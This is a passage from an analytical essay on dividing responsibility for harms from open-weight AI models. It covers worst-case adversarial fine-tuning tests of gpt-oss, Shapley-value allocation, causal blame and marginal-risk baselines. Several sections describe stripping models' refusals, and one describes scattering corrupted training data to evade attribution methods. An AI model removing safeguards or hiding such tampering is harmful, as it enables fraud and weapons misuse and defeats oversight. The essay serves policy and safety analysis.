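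A biological attack is closer to the steel example, because it requires intent, materials and laboratory skill that the model doesn't supply. Very few people would attempt one. The assessment should still cover such attacks, because even a small chance of thousands of deaths can add a lot to expected harm. A requirement to assess only likely effects, as in *Finch*, would let the developer leave them out. The developer can test how much the model would help with an attack, even though it can't predict whether anyone will attempt one.

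Other harms depend mainly on what downstream developers build and are not catastrophic. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a base model on its own sales records and builds a companion app that pressures lonely customers into spending money. The harm depends on the firm's data, design and marketing, and thousands of other firms may use the same base model for something harmless. The base developer can mention the possibility, but there is little it could usefully test. It can leave this kind of misuse out of its assessment as long as it says so.

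### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI included derivatives in its assessment of gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. OpenAI's staff then simulated this attacker by applying the company's most effective training methods to gpt-oss-120b.

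OpenAI made a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI then tried to make that version as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking, but did not release any of these versions.

The team compared the results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and those of o3, a closed OpenAI model. They used o3 as a ceiling because OpenAI had already judged it to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A modified gpt-oss no more capable than o3 would therefore probably be below that level too.

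In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most of the tests an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before the extra training. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It still scored well below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

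The extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking. It remained behind o3 on every test, and in simulated computer networks, where an attack takes several linked steps, all the models scored zero unless they had hints. Refusals had not been limiting gpt-oss's scores, since it never refused on these tests even before the extra training. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and stopping too early.

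OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level even after this training. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model. (How much a comparison with rivals should count in such a decision is a separate question.)

The team's attack may not have been the strongest possible. They had fairly little specialist data, gave the model only basic tools and did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also left the rival models unmodified, which understates how dangerous those models could become. This makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison and so biases the assessment against release. OpenAI's filtering had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without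 that cut. This result contrasts with the tenfold gain in the Singapore Consensus, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of how developers filter may matter a great deal.

Testing one release also can't show the combined effect of many. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight models could reach High or worse without any being a clear step up from the last. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

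The study's most important limit for dividing responsibility is its subject matter. It covered biology and hacking, the areas with the most potential for severe harm, but not the everyday fraud that followed from the release in the pensioner's case. It therefore largely left out the misuse that most resembles oil. It also measured only the upper limit of the model's ability, not how many people would try to misuse the model or how often they would succeed, and expected harm depends on all three.

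Even so, the study answers the argument that unknown users make assessment impossible. Like the Lucie consortium, OpenAI didn't know who would modify its model, gpt-oss. A carbon total requires adding up everybody's use, so it is incomplete if any users are unknown. But to find a ceiling on a model's ability, a developer needs only one sufficiently capable modifier, and it can do the modifying itself.

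### What other developers test

Few other developers had reported anything similar by late 2025. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released that year, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI's documentation described tests on deliberately modified versions, and none mentioned releasing the model in stages. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have used a safeguard without mentioning it.

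Practice showed some signs of change in 2026. The team behind Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, makes a non-refusing version of every model it is considering for release. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team tests these versions itself and gives outside evaluators access to them, and a manual review can block the release. These tests show what the model can already do once it stops refusing, but not what a well-funded attacker could add through further training. Testing that was the more expensive half of OpenAI's exercise.

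Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The company says it has reduced the model's capacity for cyberattacks. This approach addresses the risk of later modification, since users can't switch off a gap in a model's knowledge as they can a refusal. But testing only the released model wouldn't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning would restore.

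Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of concerns about dual use. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners examined the model under controlled conditions before wider access began, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues had found no mention of staged release, or of any other safeguard they looked for, in the documentation for the company's earlier GLM-4.5. Staging gives a developer time to reconsider before it irreversibly publishes the weights, but how much it learns in that time depends on whether anyone tests modified versions.

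### Answering for strangers

Base developers may object that a wide boundary makes them responsible for what people they have never met do. Lord Sales, one of the dissenting judges in *Finch*, had a related worry that emissions from burning oil were a matter for national policy, and that it would be inappropriate and disproportionate for a county council to decide planning applications on its own view of them. Similarly, one company can hardly decide for society whether to accept capable open-weight models.

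The majority answered that assessing an effect doesn't determine what to do about it. A council can approve a project that will do significant environmental harm, as long as it has taken the harm into account and the public has had a chance to comment. OpenAI similarly studied what gpt-oss could become before releasing it. Carbon accounting also separates counting emissions from accepting blame for them. Under the GHG Protocol, even a shop that sells appliances counts the emissions from powering them, because it can choose to stock more efficient ones.

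That reply is largely right, but the separation isn't complete, because whether a party could have foreseen a harm affects how much blame it deserves. A developer that tests a stripped version, finds it dangerous and releases the model anyway has created a record of what it knew, while a rival that never tested can plead ignorance. If blame depended only on what developers actually knew, the legally safest policy would be to test nothing. Judging developers by what a reasonable test would have found removes that advantage.

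Cost is a fairer complaint, since a small laboratory can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model. Tse and colleagues recommend scaling the work to the model, with the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and simplified evaluation for those well below them. The cheapest useful test is the one the Apertus team runs, which evaluates a version of the model that no longer refuses. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps of tampering may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Evaluating the altered copy costs more than making it, but a developer that could pay to train a base model can usually afford the evaluation.

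## Can a percentage share be calculated for each contributor?

Forecasts of harm can overlap, but dividing compensation for the 90 units of added harm in the invented example requires shares that add up to 90. Several formulas produce such shares, but they measure different things, so the modifier's share ranges from 0% to 98%.

### Compute, cost, downloads and ability

The simplest method is to choose an allocation key and divide the harm in proportion to it. One possible key is compute, which developers can count without estimating any harm. The base developer used 100,000 times as many operations as the modifier, so the modifier's share is about 0.001%, even though the modification raised expected harm from 20 to 100 units.

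Compute does not work as a basis for dividing responsibility, because removing a safeguard takes very little of it compared with training the model. It also fails the ISO standard's preferred test for an allocation key, since a modifier who used twice as much compute would not cause twice as much fraud. EU guidelines instead use compute as a threshold for deciding when a modifier takes on legal duties of its own. Dividing by cost has the same problem as dividing by compute, because the modifier's share would be below 1% if fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

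Download counts are at least some evidence of use. If people have downloaded the base model 950,000 times and the derivative 50,000 times, the modifier's share is 5%. But Longpre and colleagues thought it equally valid to credit a derivative's downloads to the base developer, which would reduce the modifier's share to zero. A copy used for fraud also counts the same as one used to summarise recipes.

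A share based on added ability depends on the test used to measure it. Removing refusals doesn't raise a model's score in mathematics or general knowledge, so by that measure the modifier contributed nothing. If the test instead counts how many of 100 requests for scam messages the model fulfils, and the score rises from 2 to 100, the modifier's share is 98%. The score of gpt-oss on OpenAI's biology questions made a similar jump after the company trained it to comply and to be better at biology. A share based on that score would credit the modifier with much knowledge that came from the original training.

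| Allocation key | Base developer | Modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 99.999% | 0.001% |
| Cost | over 99% | under 1% |
| Downloads of each party's own file | 95% | 5% |
| Ability, on a general test | 100% | 0% |
| Ability, on scam requests fulfilled | 2% | 98% |
| Harm added, in the order of events | 11% | 89% |

Only the last row is based on harm itself. It assigns the developer the 10 units that the base model added on release and the modifier the 80 units added afterward, so the split depends on who acted first.

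### The trouble with subtraction

Another approach is to estimate how much less harm there would be without each party's contribution. Without the base model, expected harm would be 10 units instead of 100, a reduction of 90. Without the modification, it would be 20, a reduction of 80. The reductions add up to 170 units, but the two parties together added only 90. The calculation counts the 80 units of joint harm twice, because removing either party would have prevented them.

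Scaling both figures down until they add up to 90 would give the developer about 48 units and the modifier about 42, which looks reasonable. The same method fails in other cases, however. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a standard puzzle from American law in which two campers each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge, which either fire alone would have destroyed. Removing one camper's fire doesn't change the loss, so subtraction gives each camper a share of zero, and scaling can't make two zeros add up to the value of the lodge.

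Something similar could easily happen with derivatives. Suppose two people independently strip the safeguards from the same base model, and fraudsters would be equally happy with either version. Removing one derivative would not reduce the victims' losses, because the fraudsters would use the other. Each modifier could truthfully say that the fraud would have happened anyway.

Lawyers call this the "but-for" test because the question is whether the harm would have happened but for one party's act. Ferey and Dehez object that it measures only what a party adds to the full group of wrongdoers. A camper's fire adds no damage when the other fire is already burning, but it would have destroyed the whole lodge on its own. They argue that a fair measure of contribution should also include what each party adds to smaller groups.

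### The Shapley value

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing what a group produces together, and Ferey and Dehez apply it to harm. The rule starts with the harm that each possible group of contributors would add to the background level. In the invented example, the base model alone adds 10 units, the modifier alone adds 0, and the two together add 90.

The next step is to imagine the parties joining one at a time and record how much harm each one adds. Two parties can join in two orders, and each party's share is the average harm it adds across both.

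| Order of arrival | Base developer adds | Modifier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer, then modifier | 10 | 80 |
| Modifier, then base developer | 90 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 40 |

The developer's share is therefore 50 units, or about 56%, and the modifier's is 40, or about 44%. The two shares add up to 90 units because each row adds up to 90.

With more parties there are many more orders, but a formula groups them together:

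*share of party i = sum, over every group S that includes i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]*

Here *n* is the number of parties, *s* is the number in group S, and *v(S)* is the harm that group S would add. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every whole number below it down to 1, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which party *i* arrives just after the other members of S, and the second is the harm that *i* adds at that moment.

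*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes an equivalent method that is quicker to calculate by hand. The harm that each group causes only by acting together is split equally among its members. The base developer alone is responsible for 10 units and shares the other 80 equally with the modifier, so the result is again 50 for the base developer and 40 for the modifier.

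The main argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies four conditions that Ferey and Dehez think a court should want. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole loss. The null player condition requires that a party that adds nothing to any group pays nothing. Symmetry requires two parties to pay the same if they add the same amount to every group. Additivity requires each party to owe the same total whether a court considers harms together or separately. If factories A and B ruin one fish farm while B and C ruin another, B owes the same total after one trial as after two.

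Symmetry is the most questionable of these for model misuse. The base model and the modification are equally necessary for the 80 units of joint harm, so the formula assigns 40 each to the developer and the modifier. It does not account for the fact that the developer built a general tool with safeguards and the modifier removed them, because it uses only the amount of harm each group would add.

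### When the base model has to come first

One of the two orders in the calculation puts the modifier before the base developer, which is impossible because a model must exist before anyone can fine-tune it. If the analyst drops that order, the base developer's share falls from 50 to 10 and the modifier's rises from 40 to 80.

Dehez considers cases of this kind, in which several wrongdoers act in a fixed sequence and each adds some damage. The Shapley value still averages over every order. If the first wrongdoer adds damage of 10 and the second adds 80, it assigns 50 to the first and 40 to the second. The averaging can be defended as a way of working out what each party adds to each group, which doesn't assume that events could have happened in a different order. A skilled modifier with no model to modify is a possible situation.

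Another problem with using the real order is that the shares depend on which steps in the chain the analyst includes. The fraudsters act after the modifier, and without them neither model would cause any fraud. If the analyst includes them, the developer adds 0 units, the modifier adds 0 and the fraudsters add all 90, so the modifier's share falls from 80 units to 0.

Even so, 50 and 40 is one of many defensible answers. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) calls a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, which requires every group to pay at least the harm it would have caused without the others. In the invented example, the developer must pay at least 10 of the 90 units, and any split that meets this minimum is acceptable. The developer could pay 10 and the modifier 80, or the developer could pay all 90.

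A court could choose within that range by giving the parties different weights, which Dehez suggests could reflect misconduct or negligence. If the modifier has a weight of 3 and the developer a weight of 1, the modifier pays 60 units, three quarters of the joint harm, and the developer pays the other 20 plus its own 10. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* compares this method to an American legal guide's advice to divide damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

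The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the weights implied by a division that seems acceptable. A judge who orders the developer to pay 30 units and the modifier 60 has treated the modifier as twice as much at fault, whether or not the judge says so. The formula can make that ratio explicit, but somebody still has to choose it.

### Who is on the list

The shares also depend on which parties the analyst includes. If the analyst includes the fraudsters and counts all possible orders, the base developer's share falls from 50 units to about 32 and the modifier's from 40 to about 27, even though nothing about either has changed. The fraudsters' share is about 32. Adding the host or the supplier of the computer chips would reduce these shares further if the harm could not have happened without them.

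Even more strangely, adding a second modifier can increase the base developer's share without increasing the total harm. Suppose again that two people strip the same base model and fraudsters would be happy with either version, so the total stays at 90. Ferey and Dehez consider a pollution case with the same structure, in which three firms poison a salmon pond. One firm's chemicals are essential to reaching the lethal dose, while either of the other two firms could supply the rest. The Shapley value assigns two thirds of the damage to the essential firm and one sixth to each of the others. If the 80 units of joint harm are divided in the same way, the base developer is assigned about 53, plus its own 10, and each modifier about 13.

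The pattern continues as more people make similar derivatives:

| Interchangeable modifiers | Base developer | Each modifier | All modifiers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 82.7 | 0.7 | 7.3 |

With thousands of modifiers, the developer would be assigned almost all the responsibility, even though each modifier deliberately removed the safeguards. A modifier could exploit this by uploading the same file under two names, which would cut the modifier's total share from 40 units to under 27. Rival base models would reduce the developer's share for the same reason. An analyst can avoid the problem by treating all the modifiers as one party, which restores the split of 50 units for the developer and 40 for the modifiers, but the axioms don't determine when to do that.

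Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, argues that any formal account of causes depends on a model of the situation, and that there isn't necessarily one right model. If an analyst leaves smoking out of a model of someone's lung cancer, for example, the model cannot identify smoking as a cause. Halpern considers this dependence an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better. That is a fair defence of the method, but the dependence also makes a percentage of little use without a list of the parties included in the model.

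### Degrees of responsibility and blame

*Responsibility and Blame*, a computer science paper by Chockler and Halpern, defines a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party alone. This measure doesn't divide responsibility among the parties.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is decisive until five of the others have switched sides, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. Those six degrees add up to 6 rather than 1, so they aren't shares of a total.

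The measure needs an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as the pensioner losing her savings to a scam written with the derivative. Removing either the base model or the modification would have prevented the loss, so the developer and the modifier each have a degree of 1, which describes the situation quite well. If a second stripped derivative had been available to the fraudster, the developer would still have a degree of 1, but the modifier's could fall to 1/2.

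Whether it falls depends on which details the causal model includes. Chockler and Halpern consider two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model that includes only who threw, but it can be 1 if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, evidence of which file the fraudster ran could double the modifier's degree of responsibility.

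The measure can also miss differences in the size of contributions. Ferey and Dehez describe a railway bridge that collapses after one person leaves a six-unit weight on it and two others leave three units each. Either the large weight or the two small ones together would have been enough to cause the collapse. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives all three people a degree of 1/2, while the Shapley value gives two thirds to the person who left the large weight and one sixth to each of the others.

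Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected given what it knew before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it is fully responsible for the death and the other nine aren't responsible, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A base developer that was 90% sure someone would strip its model and use it for fraud would have a degree of blame of 0.9. The clinic that had no idea its fine-tuning could weaken refusals would have a degree of zero.

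A lawyer might reply that the clinic should have known. Chockler and Halpern's formula can account for this, since it also works with the beliefs that a party ought to have had. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking for high blood pressure, although the danger is well documented. The formula doesn't determine which set of beliefs to use, and that choice may decide the case.

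In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) calculate a group's blame by multiplying two quantities: how much the group could have lowered the probability of the harm, and a factor that shrinks as the cost of doing so rises. They then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among the group's members.

Suppose the developer could have cut the chance of the fraud by 80 percentage points by withholding the model, but doing so would have been burdensome enough to halve its blame. The modifier could have achieved the same reduction with no burden by leaving the model's refusals in place. The developer alone then has a blame score of 0.4, and the modifier alone has 0.8. Together they also score 0.8, because they can choose the less burdensome option. Averaging what each party adds to the joint score when counted first and when counted second gives the developer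 0.2 and the modifier 0.6.

The modifier now has three quarters of the blame, compared with 44% of the added harm. The same averaging rule produced both figures, but the blame figure divides a failure to prevent harm instead of the harm itself. That is closer to what people usually mean by blame, but it also requires an estimate of what society would have lost if the model had been withheld, which is at least as hard to work out as the harm. Friedenberg and Halpern's model covers only situations in which each party acts once, and they leave sequences of actions for later work.

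### Estimating the effect of a training stage

All these calculations need numbers that nobody has for a real model. If the true harm from the base model alone were 30 units above the background level instead of 10, the Shapley shares would be 60 and 30. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much each stage of training, such as the original training or a later round of fine-tuning, contributed to a finished model's behaviour, which is easier to measure.

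They define the effect of a stage as follows:

*stage effect = behaviour of the final model − behaviour of the model that training would have produced without that stage's updates*

"Behaviour" can be any number that describes how the model responds to an input. Zhang and colleagues mostly use the log-likelihood, which rises with the probability the model gives a particular answer. For a stripped model, an investigator might use the probability that it complies with a request for a scam message.

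Training the model again without the stage would show the stage's effect but take a lot of computation, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect from records of the original training. Training consists of many small updates to the weights. For each update in the stage, they record the change it made and estimate how later updates would have enlarged, shrunk or redirected that change. They then calculate how much the change that remains at the end affects the behaviour, and add up the results for the whole stage. They need to do most of the computation only once, and can then apply the results to any new input with little extra computation.

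In one test, researchers trained a small model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but left out every 4 except for a single image inserted at one point during training. The method correctly estimated that this update had a large positive effect on the model's ability to recognise 4s. In other tests, they mislabelled some of the data or rotated the images between stages.

To check the estimates, they retrained the models with the relevant stage left out. On MNIST, the estimated and actual effects had an average correlation of about 0.95, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlations were weaker on CelebA, a large set of face photographs, at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the first, second and third stages of training. For a language model that detects toxic comments, they were between 0.86 and 0.98.

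A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate shares. Estimates that were all exactly half the true size would have a correlation of 1 with the true effects. A high correlation is enough to find the inputs on which a stage mattered most, but not to establish that a developer owes 56% of a bill.

The method is also likely to be least reliable for the base developer. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error for each stage of training. This limit grows with the square of the size of the stage's changes and exponentially with the amount of training from the start of the stage onwards. It is therefore higher for the original training, which makes huge changes and comes first, than for fine-tuning, which usually makes small changes near the end. The CelebA correlations fit this pattern, improving from the first stage to the last, but in a test on chest X-rays the last of the three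 stages had the lowest correlation.

An investigator would also need detailed records, including the sequence of weights during training and the settings of the training software. Companies that publish weights don't necessarily publish these records, and an anonymous modifier is unlikely to volunteer them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that major checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) might allow a rough reconstruction. They call it an open question whether this method works on models as large as today's leading ones, because the calculations require so much computing power, and nobody has shown that it does.

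A modifier who wanted to avoid detection could spread harmful examples throughout the training data. When Zhang and colleagues scattered deliberately corrupted examples evenly instead of concentrating them in a few batches, the method identified the affected batches less reliably.

Even with better estimates, the effects of the training stages need not add up to the total, because each stage effect is the difference made by removing that stage while keeping the others. If fine-tuning has removed a model's refusals, leaving out the fine-tuning would restore them. Leaving out the original training would mean fine-tuning a network of random numbers, which could not write a scam message or much else. Each stage would therefore appear responsible for nearly all of the harmful behaviour.

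The result also depends on what the investigator measures. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this for individual training examples in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using a model simple enough for them to calculate effects exactly. They ranked the examples by their effect on the model's error for a test image and then by their effect on the raw score it gave to an answer. The two rankings differed significantly, even though neither contained any approximation error. Removing an example and giving it more weight also led to different rankings.

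For the scam-writing model, an investigator could measure either the chance that it agrees to write the message or how convincing the message is. The modifier's fine-tuning would account for most of the change in the chance of agreement but almost none of how convincing the message is, so the modifier's share depends on which measure the investigator chooses. Choosing a test of ability for an allocation key raises the same problem, and more precise measurement doesn't solve it.

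### Intent and care

Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their scores as definitive evidence of individual fault. One stage can reflect many earlier decisions about data, labelling and infrastructure, often made by other people. They recommend the method as one part of a wider audit, and it suits that purpose well. If a developer found that one batch of fine-tuning data had weakened its model's refusals, it would know which data to examine, even if the estimate was fairly inaccurate.

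Assigning blame requires information that none of these methods measures. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of their definitions. They say President Truman was unquestionably partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision morally would also require considering what else he could have done.

If fraudsters found the clinic's accidentally weakened model as useful as a deliberately stripped one, the clinic's Shapley share would be 40 units, the same as that of a modifier who had advertised the model to criminals. That figure would correctly measure the fine-tuning's contribution to the harm, but a court would be seriously mistaken to use it to decide how severely to treat the clinic.

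## How much worse did each actor make things?

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know the marginal risk, meaning the difference that publishing would make to expected harm, rather than a percentage share of future fraud. In the invented example, the marginal risk is 90 units a year for the base developer and 80 for the modifier. Both figures assume that nobody else would have supplied something similar, and they can be much lower if somebody would have.

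### Six steps

The concept entered the debate about open-weight models mainly through Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. Their method, which they adapted from computer security, has six steps. Applied to the pensioner's case, they would look roughly like this:

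1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone fraudster with a home computer uses a stripped text model to write convincing personal messages.
2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters already cheat people with messages they write themselves, which accounts for the 10 units of background harm.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters catch many scams regardless of how the fraudster wrote them, and banks can query unusual payments.
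4. Look for evidence of added risk, given those existing risks and defences. The evidence has to show that victims lose more money, which doesn't follow from the model's ability to write a scam.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. Filters may improve, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study may still be correct, but it can't show by itself that open models increase risk. Kapoor and colleagues think the research had been so contentious partly because people were studying different steps without saying so. A researcher who asks only whether an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens will be more alarmed than one who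 first checks what is already on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk to be low at the time for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but once someone has fine-tuned an open model for the purpose, people with no particular skill can make them. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so they thought it infeasible to stop the base models from spreading, but they thought it feasible to crack down on the distribution of derivatives tailored to this abuse.

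Later evidence has weakened the judgement about software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from a research group, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. The defenders in this test had already found the flaws and written the fixes, so better tools for finding flaws would not have helped them. They needed to deliver the fixes faster. Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, so readers can easily see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

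They also acknowledged that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and can't cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. It may show that developers and social media platforms need to coordinate, but it can't make them do so.

### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and people who use the term don't always choose the same one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the concept in a 2024 report on open weights, with broad support from the companies and campaign groups that sent it comments. It counts a risk as marginal only if the risk meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technologies, including search engines and smaller AI models. It must also come from future models, beyond the risk from models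 whose weights are already public, because restricting release works best on models that nobody has published yet.

The third condition strongly affects the result. If an open model that fraudsters find just as useful is already in circulation, a new one has almost no marginal risk by definition, however careless its developer was. NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe open models doesn't make it wise to distribute another. It wanted the comparison to prevent unduly strict rules for open models, and developers can't also use a test designed for that purpose to decide how careful to be.

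*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that companies increasingly assess marginal risk in their safety policies. It calls this generally sensible, partly because marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk. Companies may compare against human performance, the state of the world in some earlier year or their own previous model. Some have recently added competitors' models as a baseline. Their policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

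The risk in that last baseline can only rise. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, a second can point to it to justify doing the same, and a third can point to both. Each company's marginal risk looks small when it decides, but none has a reason to restore the stronger safeguards they all started with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify in their policies which baseline they meant.

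Government testers also have to choose which models to compare a release with. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models. By that assessment, the release added new hacking ability compared with other open models, but not compared with all existing models.

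A closed model is an imperfect substitute for an open-weight one, however, because its developer can refuse criminals' requests and ban their accounts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. A baseline that includes closed models should therefore count what criminals can get those models to do, which may be much less than the models are capable of.

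The choice can also remove whole categories of harm from an assessment. Tse and colleagues' framework for open-weight developers leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI, because there is no substantial evidence that publishing the weights makes this risk greater than a closed release would. They plan to add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable in a document about the effects of openness, but a developer that used the framework as its only safety assessment would miss any danger that its model shares with closed ones.

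### A rival model and a replaceable modifier

Suppose a rival company has also published a base model that is slightly less useful to fraudsters than the first developer's. If the first developer had published nothing, modifiers would have stripped the safeguards from the rival's model instead, and expected harm would have been 90 units a year. With both models available, fraudsters use the first developer's, so expected harm stays at 100 units a year.

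| Base models available | Expected harm per year (invented units) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Rival's only | 90 |
| First developer's only | 100 |
| Both | 100 |

The first developer's marginal risk is now 100 − 90 = 10 units, down from 90 without the rival. It fell only because the alternative changed. The developer trained, tested and published the same model in the same way, and the same people lost the same money.

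The rival's marginal risk is zero, since withdrawing its model would leave the total at 100. Each company can therefore accurately report that its own release made little difference. But if both had withheld their models, there would have been 90 fewer units of harm. Their marginal risks add up to only 10, so the other 80 units are missing from both reports.

A modifier's marginal risk also falls if someone else would have done the same work. The modifier who removed refusals from the first developer's model raised expected harm by 80 units a year. If somebody else would have uploaded an equally good derivative on the same day, that modifier's marginal risk is zero. If the replacement would have taken a month, the marginal risk is about 7 units, and if it would have taken six months, it is 40. Removing refusals is cheap and common, so the low figures will usually be more accurate for a popular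 model. The marginal risk would be much higher for a modifier with a rare skill, such as restoring dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out of the training data.

These results are all correct. Stopping one modifier would achieve very little when others could take its place, but we can infer almost nothing from this about whether that modifier behaved badly.

### When there are more causes than the harm needs

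It is tempting to assume that if three companies create a danger together, each must account for about a third of it. An example from the debate over advanced AI shows otherwise. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. Whichever gets there first determines what happens, and each has only a 10% chance of having made its system safe enough by then. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

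*0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Going from two developers to three adds only 2.88 percentage points, because two were already very likely to cause the catastrophe. The three are identical, so any of them could call itself the third. If each reports the difference that its own withdrawal would make, the reports add up to 8.64 points out of a total of 89.28. (The Shapley value would assign each of them 29.76.)

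Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs, so removing any one of them changes it little or not at all. The two campfires that merged and burned down the lodge were a simple example. The overlap is even larger if the developers use similar technology, because a flaw in one system is then likely to be in the others.

How much the harm overlaps depends on how large each risk is. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the third developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third. Small independent risks add up. Measuring marginal risk misses most of the danger only when one actor is already likely to cause the harm, or when the harm needs just one of several suppliers. Fraud with a stripped model is an example of the second case, because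 a fraudster needs only one working model.

### Small steps and other people's recklessness

Some critics think the concept of marginal risk lends respectability to reckless behaviour. They object, among other things, that a developer can reduce the marginal risk of each release without reducing the danger, just by taking smaller steps. Suppose a rule permits any release that adds no more than 15 units of harm to what already exists. A model that raises expected harm from 10 to 100 would fail, but nine successive models that each add 10 would all pass and bring harm to the same level. Bengio and colleagues also warn that increases can compound into a large total even if each one seems acceptable.

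This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. If a rule lets each company raise the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point a month, ten companies can together raise it by ten points a month without breaking the rule, even though nobody decided that ten points was acceptable.

Another objection is moral. Suppose a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses has security so poor that it runs a 1% risk each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers then discover that another laboratory is equally careless. That doesn't make their own conduct acceptable, and critics see no reason why a developer should be excused because its competitors behave the same way.

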